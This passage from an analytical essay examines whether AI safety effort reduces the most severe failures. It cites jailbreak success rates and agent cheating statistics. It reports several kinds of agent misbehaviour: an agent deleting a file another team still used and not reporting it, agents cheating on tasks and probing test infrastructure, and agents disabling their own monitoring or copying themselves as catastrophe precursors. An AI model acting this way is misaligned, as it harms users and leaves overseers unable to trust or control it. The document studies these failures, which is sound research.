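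Joshi and colleagues compare seven models by the share of attacks that succeed with a single answer and with eight sampled answers. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which looks safest with a single answer, the share rises from 3 to 28 percent, so the single-answer test misses 89 percent of the risk. For Phi-2, the weakest, it rises from 60 to 75 percent, and the test misses 20 percent. The test misses the largest share of the risk in the models that look safest, but those models are still the safest with eight samples, and the order of the seven does not change. The numbers therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's, which is that the models that look safest hide the most dangerous tails. The caption also refers to "our simulations", so the numbers are better treated as an illustration than as measurements.

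If the pattern is real, it resembles the difference between A and C. Harmful single answers are 20 times rarer in DeepSeek-R1-Distill than in Phi-2, but attacks with eight samples are only 2.7 times less successful. Safety training may remove a model's common harmful answers more thoroughly than its rare ones. If so, ordinary tests will overstate its effect on the tail.

### Scores are not losses

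Both studies of sampled answers classify each answer as harmful or not, so they measure how often a model produces a harmful answer but not how much damage the answer causes. A rare answer is not necessarily a severe one, and most harmful answers to a test question cause no loss.

The same gap appears in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published rates of cheating in ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent. The highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using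 and finished without reporting it. This case adds as much to the cheating rate as a harmless trick to pass a test.

A large difference in how often two models cheat is still evidence about which would cause more serious incidents. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 79 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra would cause more serious incidents on these tasks only if its cheating were more than about 79 times as likely to be serious, which seems improbable. The gap between Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon is only a factor of 2.3, and without data on severity there is little reason to rule out that the one that cheated less would cause more serious incidents.

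Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 40.7 percent of the incidents negligible, 38.1 percent minor, 17.1 percent significant and 3.4 percent severe. These figures give a rough distribution of severity, but nobody knows how many uses of AI agents went well, and people are probably more likely to report incidents that did real damage.

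Multiplying each model's cheating rate by the 3.4 percent of incidents that were severe would not test for dominance. The two figures cover different kinds of misbehaviour, and using the same percentage for every model means assuming that they all have the same mix of minor and severe incidents. Under that assumption, the model with the lower cheating rate would automatically come out better at every level of severity, as B does against A.

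### Separating effort from everything else

Even a perfect record of losses would not be enough to tell whether safety work shifts the distribution, because developers do not choose their safety effort at random. A developer may spend more on safety because its system is more dangerous, which would make safety work look harmful. Or the most careful developers may also have the best engineers, which would make safety work look more effective than it is.

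Capability usually changes along with effort. Suppose a developer's safety work halves the probability of every loss at any given level of capability, while its new model's greater capability triples those probabilities. The record will then show safety spending rising and losses becoming 1.5 times as likely, even though the safety work had the effect that dominance requires.

If AI systems are too limited to cause a catastrophe, a developer will have a good record whatever it does about safety. To the extent that this has been true so far, the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about what safety effort achieves, and even weaker evidence about what the same effort would achieve with more capable systems.

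An experiment can avoid much of this problem by changing the safety measure while keeping the model the same. Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions in *Every Model Cheats*. The instructions ranged from no mention of cheating to a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant failure. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But four models cheated more under them, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the infrastructure that ran the tests.

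The models and tasks stayed the same, so differences in capability cannot explain the change. An agent that probes the systems around it may be more dangerous than one that looks up an answer, so this could be a small example of failures becoming rarer but worse. The published rates cannot confirm this, because they count both kinds of cheating equally. Adding an instruction also takes very little effort, and more intensive safety work may have different effects.

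### A study that would test the assumption

A better test would start from copies of one model and randomly assign each a different amount of safety training. It should use at least three amounts, because dominance can fail for a modest increase in effort and hold for a large one, as in the earlier example of three generations of models. The researchers should also check that the copies remain about equally capable after training. Otherwise a copy might look safer only because it had become worse at everything.

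Each level of effort must be tested with many separate training runs, because results can vary widely between runs. In the study by Chittepu and colleagues, the share of safe answers for one variant had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across three runs that differed only in their random seeds. Testing one trained model a million times gives a precise estimate of that model's safety, but not of how safe the training method's models are in general. Even if none of 20 models trained with high effort had a dangerous flaw, the method could still produce one up to 14 percent of the time, at 95 percent confidence.

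The models would then work as agents in a closed environment with simulated money, files and users, so that researchers could record what each failure damaged. Graders would rate the damage, for example as none, recoverable, serious or irreversible, without knowing how much safety training each model had received. Testing for dominance requires only the order of these grades, so the researchers would not have to decide how many recoverable failures are as bad as one irreversible failure. They should report the exceedance probability at each grade rather than a violation ratio, which would depend on the numbers assigned to the grades.

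Before collecting any data, the researchers should decide which grade counts as the tail and how large an increase in its probability they would tolerate, because no finite sample can show that there is no increase at all. Suppose, for illustration, that irreversible damage occurs in 0.5 percent of runs with low effort and that they would tolerate an increase of 0.2 percentage points. If safety training had no effect on irreversible damage, they would need about 15,000 runs at each level of effort for an 80 percent chance of ruling out an increase larger than that. If it halved the probability, they would need about 2,300. Runs that share a trained model are not fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher. Importance sampling could reduce them, but Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers, and it may work less well over the many steps of an agent's task.

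The researchers should accept dominance, within the tolerated margin, only if the high-effort models pass at every grade. A clear increase at any one grade would refute it, even if failures overall had become much rarer. The researchers should fix a small number of grades beforehand, because if they searched through dozens of possible thresholds, they would eventually find an apparent increase by chance.

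The study should also include models of several sizes. Chittepu and colleagues trained their variants on two graphics processors, so a first version with small models would be affordable. But small models cannot do as much damage, and a safety method that works on them may fail on stronger ones. If the advantage of high effort at the worst grade shrank as the models grew, that would be a warning that dominance could fail in larger models, even if every model tested still satisfied it.

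This experiment would measure the direct effect of safety training. To measure the total effect, researchers could let separate teams decide how much access and autonomy to give each model after seeing its safety results. If the teams gave the safer models more of both, the worst grade of damage could become more common even though it had become rarer under fixed conditions.

No experiment can include a loss of $1,000 billion, so the worst grade would have to consist of precursors, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring or copying itself to another machine. The experiment would not measure how often these precursors lead to a catastrophe outside the test, and that rate may also depend on safety effort.
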